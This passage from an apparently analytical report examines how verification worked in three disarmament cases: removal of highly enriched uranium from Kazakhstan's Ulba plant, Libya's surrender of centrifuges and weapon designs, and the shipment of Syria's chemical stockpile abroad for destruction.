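Theft before the Americans arrived is harder to rule out. A Kazakh newspaper reported that workers, helped by guards, stole 100 kilograms of uranium from Ulba in November 1995 and another 150 kilograms in December. The HEU was gone by then, but the reports give no reason to think the plant was well protected a year earlier. When US Defense Secretary William Perry announced the operation, he insisted that Kazakhstan had guarded the uranium properly, but Starr told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his team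 had found it vulnerable.

The skipped tests might have settled the question. If Y-12 had measured a random tenth of the cans on arrival and found them all about 9% light, bad bookkeeping would have been the obvious explanation. Babcock & Wilcox then diluted the uranium with other material, which protected against theft and later misuse but made it impossible to go back and measure the original cans.

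Kazakhstan is unlikely to have hidden the missing 50 kilograms. A government that wanted to keep them would have left them off the declaration, because declaring material that cannot then be found draws attention to it.

### What Kazakhstan received

The two governments never published the price. Starr told the Manassas Journal Messenger that the United States paid the uranium's market value, which stayed secret at Kazakhstan's request, plus a $20 million aid package. The package included a $2 million shipment of medical supplies. Kazakhstan's ambassador put the total at $20 million to $30 million in cash and goods. Time had earlier reported about $100 million, citing a Pentagon source, but that figure may include aid that Kazakhstan would have received anyway. Starr recalls a Kazakh official complaining that the Americans were offering what his country already had.

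Part of the payment was in ordinary equipment and vehicles. By August 1997 the United States had delivered items including 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 Nikon cameras, eight pursuit vehicles, five minivans and four buses.

According to Starr, serious negotiations over the aid package began only once the uranium was in the United States. Kazakhstan had therefore given up most of its bargaining power before it knew what it would get, which was a better sign of its intentions than the shipment alone. Because the price was kept secret, it is unclear whether Kazakhstan was paid by the kilogram. An owner paid that way has a reason to hand over every can, but also to exaggerate how much uranium the cans contain.

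### An easy case for verification

Project Sapphire started with several advantages that later removals lacked. Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant and depended on Russia for the enriched uranium that Ulba turned into fuel, so new production was close to zero. The HEU was stored at one plant. The government had disclosed it voluntarily, had decided against nuclear weapons and was joining a treaty that would bring inspectors into its facilities. American officials therefore had little reason to suspect a hidden stock, and their main concern was theft.

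The government cooperated, but not everyone at the plant did. The *After Action Report* describes one Ulba employee who repeatedly gave the Americans false information and led two of them into a building where a container of uranium and beryllium was on fire. The team eventually kept him away from almost all of its work.

Nobody had an independent figure for how much HEU Ulba should have had. After the announcement, a Minatom spokesman, Vitaly Nasonov, said the plant could have held only about 194 kilograms, but the Americans had collected roughly three times as much. If Minatom's records could omit some 400 kilograms at a major Soviet plant, they were little help in showing that nothing else was missing. The Americans also removed the HEU before inspectors had finished establishing what was at Ulba. In July 1995 the trade press was still reporting on the inspectors' work to verify the plant's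 initial stock of low-enriched uranium.

The removal was strong evidence that a large quantity of highly enriched uranium had left Ulba, but it did not show whether Kazakhstan had hidden any. The reasons to believe it had not were its wider behaviour and its disclosure of a stock that Russia seemed to have forgotten.

### What stayed elsewhere in Kazakhstan

The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994) transcribes the press conference of 23 November 1994, where a reporter asked whether this was all the material in Kazakhstan. Perry said he could not be certain there was no other such source, but added, "As far as we know, this is it." He may have been right if he meant unguarded weapons-grade uranium. But Kazakhstan still had other material that could be used in weapons, some of it only after further processing. It also had Soviet warheads on its territory, which it was sending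 to Russia separately.

| Place | Material | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Aktau, unused reactor fuel | 2,900 kg at 26% enrichment | Went to Ulba for dilution under a project that began in 2001 |
| Aktau, used reactor fuel | Plutonium and uranium, enough for 775 weapons | Moved to storage in eastern Kazakhstan by November 2010 |
| Institute of Nuclear Physics | Almost 74 kg of HEU in used fuel | Returned to Russia, December 2008 to May 2009 |
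| Semipalatinsk nuclear test site | About 200 kg of plutonium left from tests | Secured over 17 years |

The Soviet Union built the BN-350 reactor at Aktau, on the Caspian Sea, to breed plutonium. Its unused fuel weighed 2,900 kilograms. If that figure is the weight of the uranium alone, the fuel, at 26% enrichment, contained about 750 kilograms of U-235, or 30 significant quantities. That is more than was removed from Ulba in 1994, although some of the fuel may have reached Aktau later. The fuel was still HEU, but it was less attractive to a bomb-maker than Ulba's metal, and Kazakhstan could not enrich it further.

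The used fuel at Aktau was a larger problem. SEJ's *US, Kazakhstan Secure Weapons-Grade Plutonium From Soviet-era Reactor* (2010) gives an estimate of enough material for 775 weapons. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia security experts help Kazakhstan safely transport, store Soviet-era bomb materials*, workers loaded the fuel into 60 casks of 100 tons each, which travelled for four days by train to Kurchatov and onward by truck. LAist reports that the IAEA placed the final seal at the storage site, on the old Semipalatinsk testing ground, and that the casks should last half a century. Because the material never left Kazakhstan, this was sealing under inspection rather than removal to outside custody.

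The fuel from the Institute of Nuclear Physics went to Russia. World Nuclear News' *Kazakh HEU returned to Russia* reports four rail shipments, the last more than 14 years after Project Sapphire.

No owner was keeping accounts of the plutonium at Semipalatinsk, and even a thorough audit of Ulba would not have found it. According to Knight Science Journalism's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Russia had abandoned the site, and scavengers were searching it for copper and rails when an official from the Los Alamos laboratory reported the plutonium. Securing it took 17 years and $150 million.

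## Libya's centrifuges and weapon designs, 2003 to 2009

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longest-range missiles. It had worked on the nuclear programme in secret for about two decades and bought nearly all the equipment abroad, much of it from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's enrichment plant. Investigators could therefore compare Libya's account with its suppliers' records and memories, which nobody had been able to do for the uranium at Ulba.

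Libya quietly approached British and American intelligence in March 2003. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official who coordinated the American effort, testified that the talks were still going on in October, when four Western governments diverted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the BBC China (*Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, 2004). Libya then let American and British experts visit its secret sites.

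Officials and legislators in Washington disagreed about Gaddafi's motives. At a September 2004 hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), DeSutter found it instructive that Libya made its first approach as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, argued that Gaddafi had wanted to escape sanctions for years and that the seizure of the shipment finally persuaded him. Curt Weldon, a Republican who had met Gaddafi twice that year, said Gaddafi had told him he did not want to suffer what Saddam Hussein had.

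All three pressures probably mattered, but the seizure mattered particularly for verification. Once Libya knew that foreign agencies were watching its suppliers, it had little to gain from hiding anything they might already have seen, though it had less reason to disclose what they had missed.

### Dividing the work with the IAEA

The IAEA and the two governments spent the next month arguing over who was in charge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA the job of checking Libya's nuclear material, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, at first insisted that the agency would verify alone, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. American officials thought they and the British should lead, since Gaddafi had made his decision in talks with them. The two sides also disagreed about how far Libya had progressed. The Southeast Missourian's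 *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program* (2004) reports that the IAEA thought Libya was nowhere near a weapon, while the American and British governments thought it was further along than the agency realised.

The dispute was partly about preserving evidence. Traces on a smuggled centrifuge can show who made it and whether it has been used, but careless handling can destroy them. One source quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) warned that governments doing their own verification would be "tampering with the forensics". The IAEA had not received an invitation when American, British and Libyan officials met in London that January.

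According to the IAEA Bulletin, ElBaradei agreed on 19 January with John Bolton, the US under secretary for arms control, and his British counterpart that the IAEA would verify, while the United States and Britain would handle logistics, especially moving equipment and material out of the country. One diplomat told the Southeast Missourian that the two governments would in practice still conduct their own investigations.

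The IAEA had some control over the evidence even though it did not hold it. Its inspectors accompanied the American and British experts who listed and packed the nuclear items. The inspectors also sealed some of the centrifuge equipment and documents. The United States stored the sealed items separately and agreed to invite the IAEA whenever it opened them. The IAEA sent two officials from countries that already had nuclear weapons to inspect the weapon designs, presumably to avoid spreading the information further.

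### The flight and the ship

The removals took almost six years, although most of the cargo left in the first three months.

| Date | Destination | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2004 | United States, by air | Nuclear weapon designs |
| 26 January 2004 | Tennessee, by air | Uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges and parts, documents, five missile guidance sets |
| Early March 2004 | North Carolina, by ship | Remaining centrifuge parts, conversion plant, five Scud-C missiles and their launchers |
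| 8 March 2004 | Russia, by air | About 16 kg of HEU in unused reactor fuel |
| April 2004 | United States | Small uranium samples that Libya had irradiated in its reactor |
| 2006 | Russia | 3 kg of HEU in unused reactor fuel |
| 21 December 2009 | Russia, by air | 5.2 kg of HEU in used reactor fuel |

The January flight to Tennessee carried the most sensitive equipment. Tobey (2014), a former US official, describes in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* how Americans, Britons and Libyans worked together for almost five hours at night to load 17 pallets onto a military transport with its insignia painted over. The cargo weighed 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes). The guidance sets on board took up little room, but Libya's Scud-C missiles could not work without them. The U.S. Department of Energy (2004) dates this removal to 27 January, but DeSutter and Tobey put it on the 26th.

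The remaining cargo went by ship, on the *Industrial Challenger*. Don Mahley, the senior American on the ground, had eight days to load it, but Libya delivered only ten of the 55 truckloads in the first three days. Mahley complained to Musa Kusa, the Libyan intelligence chief. After midnight, Libya closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic, and the cargo arrived on time.

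Accounts of the ship's load differ by a factor of two. When it left, a White House spokesman put the load at 500 tons (Arab News, 2004). Six months later DeSutter told Congress that the ship had carried over 1,000 metric tons, and Tobey also gives 1,000 tons. The later figure is probably more accurate, since the Americans had unloaded the cargo by then.

The IAEA's dates are not always reliable either. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), issued that May, dates the conversion plant's removal to late January. But the published lists of the January cargo do not include the plant, and both the White House and Tobey put conversion equipment on the March ship. The report dates the centrifuges' removal to between late January and early March, which fits the other accounts.

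The plant could turn uranium concentrate, which is milled and partly purified ore, into several other compounds. It could not make uranium hexafluoride because the supplier never delivered that part of the plant. Libya therefore had to import the gas to feed its centrifuges.

### The uranium that went to Russia

Libya's HEU was fuel for a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli, which Libya had declared to the IAEA long before. The IAEA Bulletin reports that the fuel flown out on 8 March 2004 was 80% enriched and contained about 13 kilograms of U-235. The United States paid the $700,000 cost. Fox News' *Libya Returning Weapons-Grade Uranium to Russia* says that shipment weighed 17 kilograms and describes a second one of 3 kilograms. Between the two shipments, Russia sent Libya 14 kilograms of low-enriched fuel in exchange, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Delivers Low-Enriched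 Uranium To Libya* (2005).

The three HEU consignments totaled about 25 kilograms of uranium. Even if all of it was 80% enriched, it contained about 20 kilograms of U-235, less than one significant quantity. The centrifuges mattered more, because a working plant could have produced HEU for years.

The last 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium caused the most trouble. On 20 November 2009 Libya ordered American and Russian technicians to stop preparing the fuel for shipment, although it had signed agreements with both governments. A Russian Antonov-124 waited for two days and left empty on the 25th. The leaked U.S. Embassy Tripoli cable *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009) describes seven five-ton casks left at Tajoura with a working crane that could lift them and one visible guard, whose gun may not have been loaded. Each cask had two IAEA seals, which were adequate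 for transport but not for storage. The technicians feared that heat from the fuel could crack the casks within three months.

The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal U.S.-Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010) attributes the refusal to Libyan anger at how slowly relations with Washington were improving. Libya relented after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephoned its foreign minister. Meanwhile, technicians returned on 6 December, found more guards and a disabled crane, and measured the radiation from the casks. Scoop's *Libyan Heu Shipment Secure; No Decision yet Regarding Next*, another leaked cable, records that the casks' contents had not changed. The fuel left before dawn on 21 December.

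The used fuel had little military value to Libya, but withholding it still gave the government some leverage. The United States had linked each round of rewards to a completed phase of disarmament. It lifted travel restrictions after the first phase, allowed most trade and investment after the second, and released more than $1 billion in frozen assets after the third, in September 2004. By 2009 Libya had received most of what the United States had to offer, and the fuel was one of the few things Libya could still withhold.

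During the standoff, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam asked what had happened to the centrifuges. US Energy Department staff replied that the United States had destroyed any it received and could not return them in their original form, according to the U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Final Heu Shipment Departs Libya* (2009). Tobey wrote five years later that much of the cargo from the January flight was still at Oak Ridge. Both could be true if the Americans broke up complete centrifuges and kept other items, and in either case Libya could not get its programme back just by asking for it.

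### Checking Libya's story against its suppliers'

Libya began by giving the IAEA a four-page chronology on 29 December 2003. The agency spent nearly five years checking and extending it.

The uranium concentrate was the easiest item to check. Libya said it had imported 2,263 tonnes between 1978 and 1981, all from Niger. The two producers' documents showed 6,367 drums containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, which gave the inspectors an independent total to check their count against. Libya took several months to rearrange the drums at a desert store in Sabha so that they could be counted. A second IAEA report from 2004, also called *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), describes the inspection that July, when the inspectors found exactly 6,367 drums. They took radiation measurements from 160 chosen at random, then weighed and sampled another 23. If someone had replaced the contents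 of 1% of the drums, the 160 measurements alone would have had about an 80% chance of including at least one of them.

Uranium hexafluoride was harder to verify. Libya said it had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the Khan network but had received only three cylinders, containing about two tonnes. Two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contain a little under 10 kilograms of U-235, too little for a significant quantity even if a plant could extract all of it, while 20 tonnes contain about 96 kilograms. Members of the network also told the IAEA in interviews that only the smaller amount had reached Libya. But the agency couldn't establish where the material came from, even after comparing its impurities with historical databases.

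Libya had 20 complete centrifuges of a basic model, the L-1, and most of the parts for another 200. It also had two complete centrifuges of a more advanced model, the L-2, and had ordered 10,000 more. Many parts for these had arrived since December 2002, but none of the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. The inspectors found L-2 components in unopened boxes, which supported Libya's statement that it had not assembled them. They also studied shipping documents and Libya's payments to the network.

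Inspectors took swipe samples and found particles of both low- and highly enriched uranium on centrifuge parts and on the floor of a test site. This at first seemed to contradict Libya's claim that it had never enriched uranium. Libya said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment, and at least one casing had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge components to sample for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

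In March 2004 a container of L-2 centrifuge parts turned up in Libya. It had travelled on the BBC China, but the authorities who seized the ship's centrifuge cargo the previous October had missed it. Libya told the IAEA, and the container left the country like the rest of the equipment. Libya might have expected the container to be discovered eventually through the suppliers' records, and parts without rotors were of little use to a government that had just given up its programme. Still, reporting it was better evidence of good faith than handing over items that the Americans had already listed. Because the container arrived after Libya's declaration, even a perfect audit in December would not have found it.

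Other parts that Libya had ordered never arrived. A State Department official offered three explanations in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or someone else had them. In the last case, the parts would endanger other countries, and no search of Libya could find them.

### What Libya left out

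The suppliers' evidence also exposed gaps in Libya's account. Libya had said that it decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with the network's help. Early in 2007, members of the network told the IAEA about earlier dealings, and Libya then admitted that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984 and that the two sides had made a deal around 1990. As the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out, this admission moved the date of first contact back by about a decade.

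The IAEA learned from former employees of an intermediary company that Libya had also obtained, but not declared, designs for a plant that could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. Libya showed the agency microfiches of the designs in December 2006, three years after promising full transparency. Inspectors traced some of the engineers, who remembered designing secret facilities for a hot, dry climate without knowing who the client was. The numbers on the two boxes that held the microfiches were not consecutive, which suggested that others were missing, but Libya said it had nothing more.

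These omissions concerned old contacts and paperwork, and the IAEA found no sign that Libya had built the plant. They may have been due to poor records or embarrassment. But they show that Libya, though willing to open any site on request, had not volunteered everything it knew, so inspectors had to know enough to ask.

In its closing report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA graded its confidence. It called a statement "consistent" if it agreed with all the available information, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little information to confirm it but nothing credible to contradict it.

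| Libya's statement | Main evidence | IAEA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| It imported 2,263 tonnes of concentrate | Producers' documents, drum count, laboratory analysis | Consistent |
| Enriched particles came on foreign equipment | Swipe samples, parts from Pakistan | Consistent |
| It received only some of the L-2 parts it ordered | Inspection, interviews, payment and shipping records | Consistent |
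| It received only about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride from the network | Interviews | Not inconsistent |
| It received no equipment for the plutonium plant | Interviews, microfiches, visits | Not inconsistent |
| It did no work on the weapon designs | Interviews, visits to factories and institutes | Not inconsistent |

The agency did well where it could examine objects and compare them with a supplier's paperwork. It was less sure about things Libya said had never happened. In September 2008 it declared the reported issues closed, but it was still working towards a conclusion that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

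The American government had reached a conclusion sooner, in September 2004, when DeSutter told Congress that the United States had verified "with reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated its weapons programmes or arranged to do so.

### The weapon designs

In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya had also received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* cites reports that the design resembled a Chinese warhead from the 1960s, that key parts of it were missing, and that the weapon would not have fitted on Libya's Scud-C missiles. An American and British team received the documents on 20 January 2004, and the IAEA sealed them before the papers left Libya two days later.

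The IAEA could confirm that these papers had gone to the United States, but not that they were the only ones. Libya insisted that it had never had any other weapon documents and had received none in electronic form. The IAEA wrote in May 2004 that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. A second set of drawings could have been in a drawer or, if scanned, on a disk, whereas extra centrifuges would have needed a building and would probably have left a trail of invoices. Hidden copies of AI model weights would be similarly hard to rule out.

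Libya's centrifuge documents gave the inspectors good reason to be cautious. In January 2004 Libya surrendered one L-2 drawing, one L-1 schematic and some other papers. It later produced another L-1 drawing, a hard drive and two compact disks, which held a full set of L-1 drawings with assembly and test manuals, and similar data for the L-2. The first handover therefore contained only a small part of Libya's centrifuge information. Libya gave up the rest without a search, but for a time it still had digital documents that were much better than the original papers the Americans held.

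Copies of weapon information also existed outside Libya. By 2008 the IAEA had interviewed members of the Khan network and examined their computer files. It concluded that the network had substantial sensitive information on making a nuclear weapon, much of it electronic. Some members had documents on casting and machining HEU and on testing weapon components, and these were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Even if Libya had kept nothing, it might have been able to buy the information again, and other customers might have been able to buy it too.

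Removing the papers still had some value. It meant that no one could steal them in Libya, and it preserved the originals for forensic work on the paper and printing date. Using interviews and help from Pakistan, the IAEA identified the likely origin of most of the information and the route it had taken.

To judge whether Libya could use any copy it had kept of the weapon designs, the inspectors visited universities, military workshops, missile plants and parts of a giant irrigation project that press reports had linked to secret weapons work. They found some useful machine tools but no facility for making weapon components, and concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture them. ElBaradei's May 2004 report called it surprising that a country spending so much on enrichment had never assessed the designs. But without HEU or a suitable workshop, Libya could have done little with the designs.

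### What surfaced after Gaddafi

The most serious failure of Libya's declarations concerned chemical weapons. In March 2004 Libya declared about 23 tonnes of mustard agent, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, and destroyed more than 3,000 munitions. The agent stayed in Libya awaiting destruction. Mahley's team had found mustard agent in plastic jugs, in warehouses protected only by a padlock, and insisted that Libya move it to a bunker in the desert.

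After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government acknowledged chemical munitions he had never declared. Libya finished destroying them in January 2014, according to Tobey. DeSutter's "reasonable certainty" had covered chemical as well as nuclear weapons, so the American finding of 2004 was wrong about the chemical weapons.

Libya had made its mustard agent at its own plant at Rabta, so the inspectors had no foreign seller who could tell them how much agent Libya had received or how many shells it had filled. This probably made the hidden munitions easier to miss. The cross-checks that worked well for Libya's centrifuges would be much weaker against a country that builds its own centrifuges.

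The uranium concentrate also stayed behind. It was bulky and could not fuel a bomb without conversion and enrichment, and Libya had given up the equipment for both. After 2011, Libya split between rival authorities. In March 2023 the IAEA reported that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of uranium were missing from a site outside the government's control. That is almost exactly what ten average drums from the 2004 count would hold. Forces in eastern Libya soon said they had found the drums nearby. Without the 2004 inventory, nobody could have said how many were missing.

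### Did Libya teach other governments not to disarm?

In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during the uprising against him, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already argued in March that the United States had lured Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. Iran's leaders made a similar point.

The American record does not support the charge about security promises. DeSutter told Congress in 2004 that the United States had given Libya no security assurances. At the same hearing, Sherman asked whether anyone had promised to rescue Gaddafi from an internal or external threat, and Weldon answered that Gaddafi had asked for nothing. This clears the Americans of breaking a promise, but it would hardly reassure another leader in the same position, because Libya had given up its weapons programmes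 in return for better relations and two of the governments that removed them later joined the campaign against it.

Defenders of the Libyan deal reply that Gaddafi gave up nothing that could have saved him. In 2003 he had no bomb, no working cascade of centrifuges, no means of making uranium hexafluoride and no workshop for weapon components. Foreign intelligence agencies knew about the programme and were breaking up the network that supplied it. If he had refused to disarm, he would have faced continued sanctions and perhaps an attack well before 2011. The deal gave him seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition. Tobey argues that the removals and destruction also made it harder for Gaddafi to use chemical weapons on the people who rose against him.

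This is a good answer for a country at Libya's stage, with a failing programme that others have already discovered, but it is much less convincing for one that already has weapons. When Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, the North Koreans angrily rejected the comparison, pointing out that they had nuclear weapons while Libya had only begun trying to make them. North Korea had far more to lose by shipping everything out first and relying on goodwill afterwards.

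Gaddafi's overthrow also makes verification harder, because a government that fears the same outcome has a reason to hide something as insurance or to delay the final shipment until it has received what it wants. Libya had done both before the overthrow, hiding chemical munitions and delaying the shipment of its last casks of fuel.

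## Syria's chemical stockpile, 2013 to 2014

Syria hid part of its stockpile and delayed removal of the rest, on a much larger scale than Libya and during a civil war. Between January and June 2014 it delivered more than 1,000 tonnes of declared chemicals to an international mission, which took them abroad for destruction. The last load left almost six months late, and Syria kept an undeclared stock, part of which inspectors found only in 2026.

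The Syrian government had denied for years that it had chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The Arms Control Association's *Last Chemical Arms Materials Leave Syria* recounts how the United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia, Syria's ally, for Syria instead to give up its chemical weapons and join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. Syria joined on 14 September. As with Iraq in 1991, the handover was weak evidence of the government's intentions, because refusing might have meant being bombed.

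### Why the chemicals had to leave Syria

States normally destroy their chemical weapons at home, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, so a government that shipped Syria's stockpile away to destroy it would have broken the treaty.

Security Council Resolution 2118, adopted on 27 September 2013, removed this obstacle by authorising UN members to acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy Syrian chemical weapons identified by the OPCW's director-general (OPCW, 2025).

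The main reason for using that power was a lack of time. On the same day, the OPCW's Executive Council, in which member states take decisions, told Syria to eliminate its whole stock by the middle of 2014. Destruction plants take years to build and run. The United States began destroying its stockpile in 1990 and finished in 2023. A plant in Syria would also have been in a war zone. Syria argued in its plan that it could meet the deadline only if the destruction took place abroad.

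*Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a consultant's review for the OPCW, describes the operation's immediate aim as making sure nobody could use the weapons in the war. Moving the chemicals out of the country would achieve that long before they were all destroyed.

Finding a country that would take the chemicals was hard. Norway turned down an American request in October. In mid-November Rappler reported that Albania, which had destroyed its own Communist-era chemical weapons, was considering another request while many Albanians protested. Prime Minister Edi Rama refused later that day. The United States then offered to neutralise the most dangerous chemicals on a ship in international waters, so that no country would have to host the work.

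The OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, a decision of 15 November 2013, separated ownership from possession. Syria would own the chemicals until they were destroyed, but it lost possession, jurisdiction and control as soon as they left its territory. Countries that carried or treated the chemicals did not count as possessors and so did not take on a possessor's duties under the treaty. The Council added that the arrangement set no precedent.

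Syria's ownership therefore gave it no right to get anything back, unlike ownership of plutonium deposited under the IAEA Statute. As the owner, Syria could still check that nobody was keeping its chemicals, because the custodians had to admit OPCW inspectors and help Syrian representatives observe the transport and destruction. Syria said it could not pay for the work abroad, and by September 2015 other governments had put just over €50 million into a fund for that work.

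### From the depots to the quay at Latakia

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, including only about 20 tonnes of mustard agent, which was ready to use. Much of the rest was ingredients for sarin, which Syria stored separately and combined only when it wanted to make the agent. Syria destroyed its 120 tonnes of one ingredient, isopropanol, at home. Isopropanol is a common alcohol used in cleaning products, so shipping it away would have achieved little when anyone can buy more. Removing another ingredient, methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), did far more to limit how much sarin Syria could make, because DF has almost no civilian use and is much harder to obtain.

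According to The Trench, a blog on disarmament, OPCW staff called the chemicals with the earlier removal deadline "Priority 1" and those with the later one "Priority 2". Priority 1 included mustard agent, DF and a few other key ingredients.

A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the removal from October 2013 to September 2014. Euronews reported that Syria was responsible for packing the chemicals and driving them to its Mediterranean port of Latakia, partly along a highway where rebels were active. Other governments supplied much of the equipment, including Russian armoured trucks and American satellite trackers. In Kazakhstan, American technicians had packed every can of uranium themselves, whereas the inspectors in Syria relied more heavily on comparing records from different points on the route.

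The first of these records came from the depots, where inspectors checked what Syria had declared. Some sites were too dangerous to visit, so the OPCW used tamper-proof, GPS-controlled video cameras that could confirm where the footage was filmed. Trapp considers this an acceptable substitute. It was still weaker than a visit, because an inspector can check places that the person holding the camera leaves out.

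Inspectors at Latakia tested a random selection of the chemicals before loading, using portable Raman spectrometers, which shine a laser at a substance and measure the light it scatters. Different molecules scatter light in different patterns, so the instrument can show whether a container marked as DF holds DF. The inspectors left full sampling and laboratory analysis until the chemicals were out of Syria.

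This got the chemicals out faster, but it meant the mission accepted containers before fully testing their contents. If Syria had filled some with water and the random checks had missed them, the later analysis should have exposed the fraud. American staff had skipped the equivalent tests on Kazakhstan's uranium.

The chain of custody consisted of depot inspections, reports of each movement, loading papers from Latakia, unloading papers from the ports of arrival and records from the destruction plants. Trapp concludes that these records together gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any material.

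He relied on the OPCW's documents and staff, and the organisation commented on his draft, so his review was not an independent audit. But plants in several countries handled the chemicals, so a large shortfall would have been hard to hide from all of them. The records' main limitation was that they began with the depots Syria had declared.

### Neutralising the chemicals at sea

Two cargo ships, the Danish *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian *Taiko*, collected the chemicals from Latakia. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Third shipment of chemical weapons leaves the Syrian port of Lattakia* (2014) lists naval escorts from China, Denmark, Norway and Russia, with Britain joining in international waters. Finland put experts aboard the Danish ship. After taking on a load, a ship returned to sea and waited for the next load.

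After taking on its final load, the *Ark Futura* sailed to Gioia Tauro in southern Italy and transferred its mustard agent and DF to the *Cape Ray*, an American ship carrying mobile units for hydrolysis, which breaks molecules apart by reacting them with water. The crew mixed the mustard agent with hot water because the agent barely dissolves in cold water. The reaction removed the chlorine from each molecule, producing hydrochloric acid and thiodiglycol, a much less toxic liquid. Water similarly removes fluorine from DF, producing acids. The crew then added caustic soda to neutralise the acids.

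The process turned weapons into hazardous industrial waste. The waste contained thiodiglycol, which is on the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, so it made sense to track the waste too and send it to plants that could destroy it completely.

| Material | Where it was destroyed |
|---|---|
| About 560 tonnes of mustard agent and DF | Aboard the *Cape Ray*, by hydrolysis |
| Liquid waste from the mustard agent | GEKA, Germany |
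| Liquid waste from the DF, and solid waste | Ekokem, Finland |
| Some other chemicals, including two key weapon ingredients | Veolia and Mexichem plants, United Kingdom |
| Most remaining chemicals | Ekokem, Finland, and Veolia, Texas |
| About 120 tonnes of isopropanol | Syria |

The Pentagon had expected the work at sea to take about 60 days, and the crew finished ahead of schedule in mid-August. The plants on land took longer, and Trapp reports that by December 2015 they had still not destroyed the last of the hydrogen fluoride, another of the declared chemicals. He also criticises the OPCW and its members for responding slowly to environmental groups around the Mediterranean, who had little information about what the *Cape Ray* would be doing.

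### Six months of delay

Syria missed every deadline for getting the chemicals out.

| Date | Deadline or event | What had left Syria |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2013 | Deadline for Priority 1 chemicals | Nothing |
| 7 January 2014 | First load leaves Latakia | One load, from two sites |
| 5 February 2014 | Deadline for Priority 2 chemicals | Fewer than three loads |
| 19 March 2014 | Joint Mission announces progress | 45.6% |
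| 20 March 2014 | Eleventh consignment leaves | 49.3% |
| 24 April 2014 | Last load before a two-month gap | About 92% |
| 27 April 2014 | Renegotiated deadline | About 92% |
| 23 June 2014 | Final load leaves | All the declared chemicals due to go abroad |

Reuters reported that 45.6% of the chemicals had been removed, but another consignment raised the total within a day. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *More movement of chemicals out of Syria boosts removals* (2014) reports that Syria had by then delivered 82.6% of the Priority 2 chemicals but only 34.8% of the Priority 1 chemicals, which should have gone first. These shares imply that Priority 1 chemicals made up about 70% of the total and roughly nine-tenths of what was still in Syria. In Syria's favour, all its declared mustard agent, the part of the stockpile it could have used immediately, had already gone.

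Syrian and Russian officials blamed the war for the delay. The roads were dangerous, and a Russian diplomat said that militants had infested the area around the last depot and that Syria had therefore taken a "calculated risk" by moving the chemicals at all. American officials mostly rejected this explanation. A State Department spokesman agreed that security had recently worsened but said Syria should have emptied the depot earlier, when the route was safer. He also pointed out that the final load moved shortly after an OPCW meeting on 17 June at which many governments had criticised the delay.

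The pace of deliveries partly supports the American view. Three shipments left in the five weeks to 10 February, and eight more in the five and a half weeks after. The Joint Mission had been urging Syria to move larger quantities on a predictable schedule, and UN News' *Joint UN-OPCW mission welcomes mustard gas shipment out of Syria* quotes the mission's head, Sigrid Kaag, repeating the request in late February. The war was still going on, so political will or better preparation probably explains much of the improvement. Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's director-general, was more generous and said Syria's cooperation had met the requirements despite the delays, though he needed that cooperation to continue.

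The Syrian government could have benefited from delay even if it did not want to keep the chemicals. While they were in its depots, foreign governments needed it to guard them and bring them to the port, and new air strikes would have put that cooperation at risk. Syria also needed vehicles and other equipment for this work, and Rappler reported in November 2013 that governments still disagreed over supplying items that could have military uses.

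The original plan strengthened this leverage because it required the ships to wait until every chemical had left Syria before delivering any for destruction. By holding back the last 100 tonnes, or 8%, Syria could delay the destruction of more than 1,000 tonnes already at sea, while the crews and escorts waited. The *Taiko* left on 8 June, as scheduled, and the *Ark Futura* had to take some of the chemicals meant for the *Taiko*. If the ships had delivered each load promptly, Syria could have delayed the destruction of only the 100 tonnes it held back.

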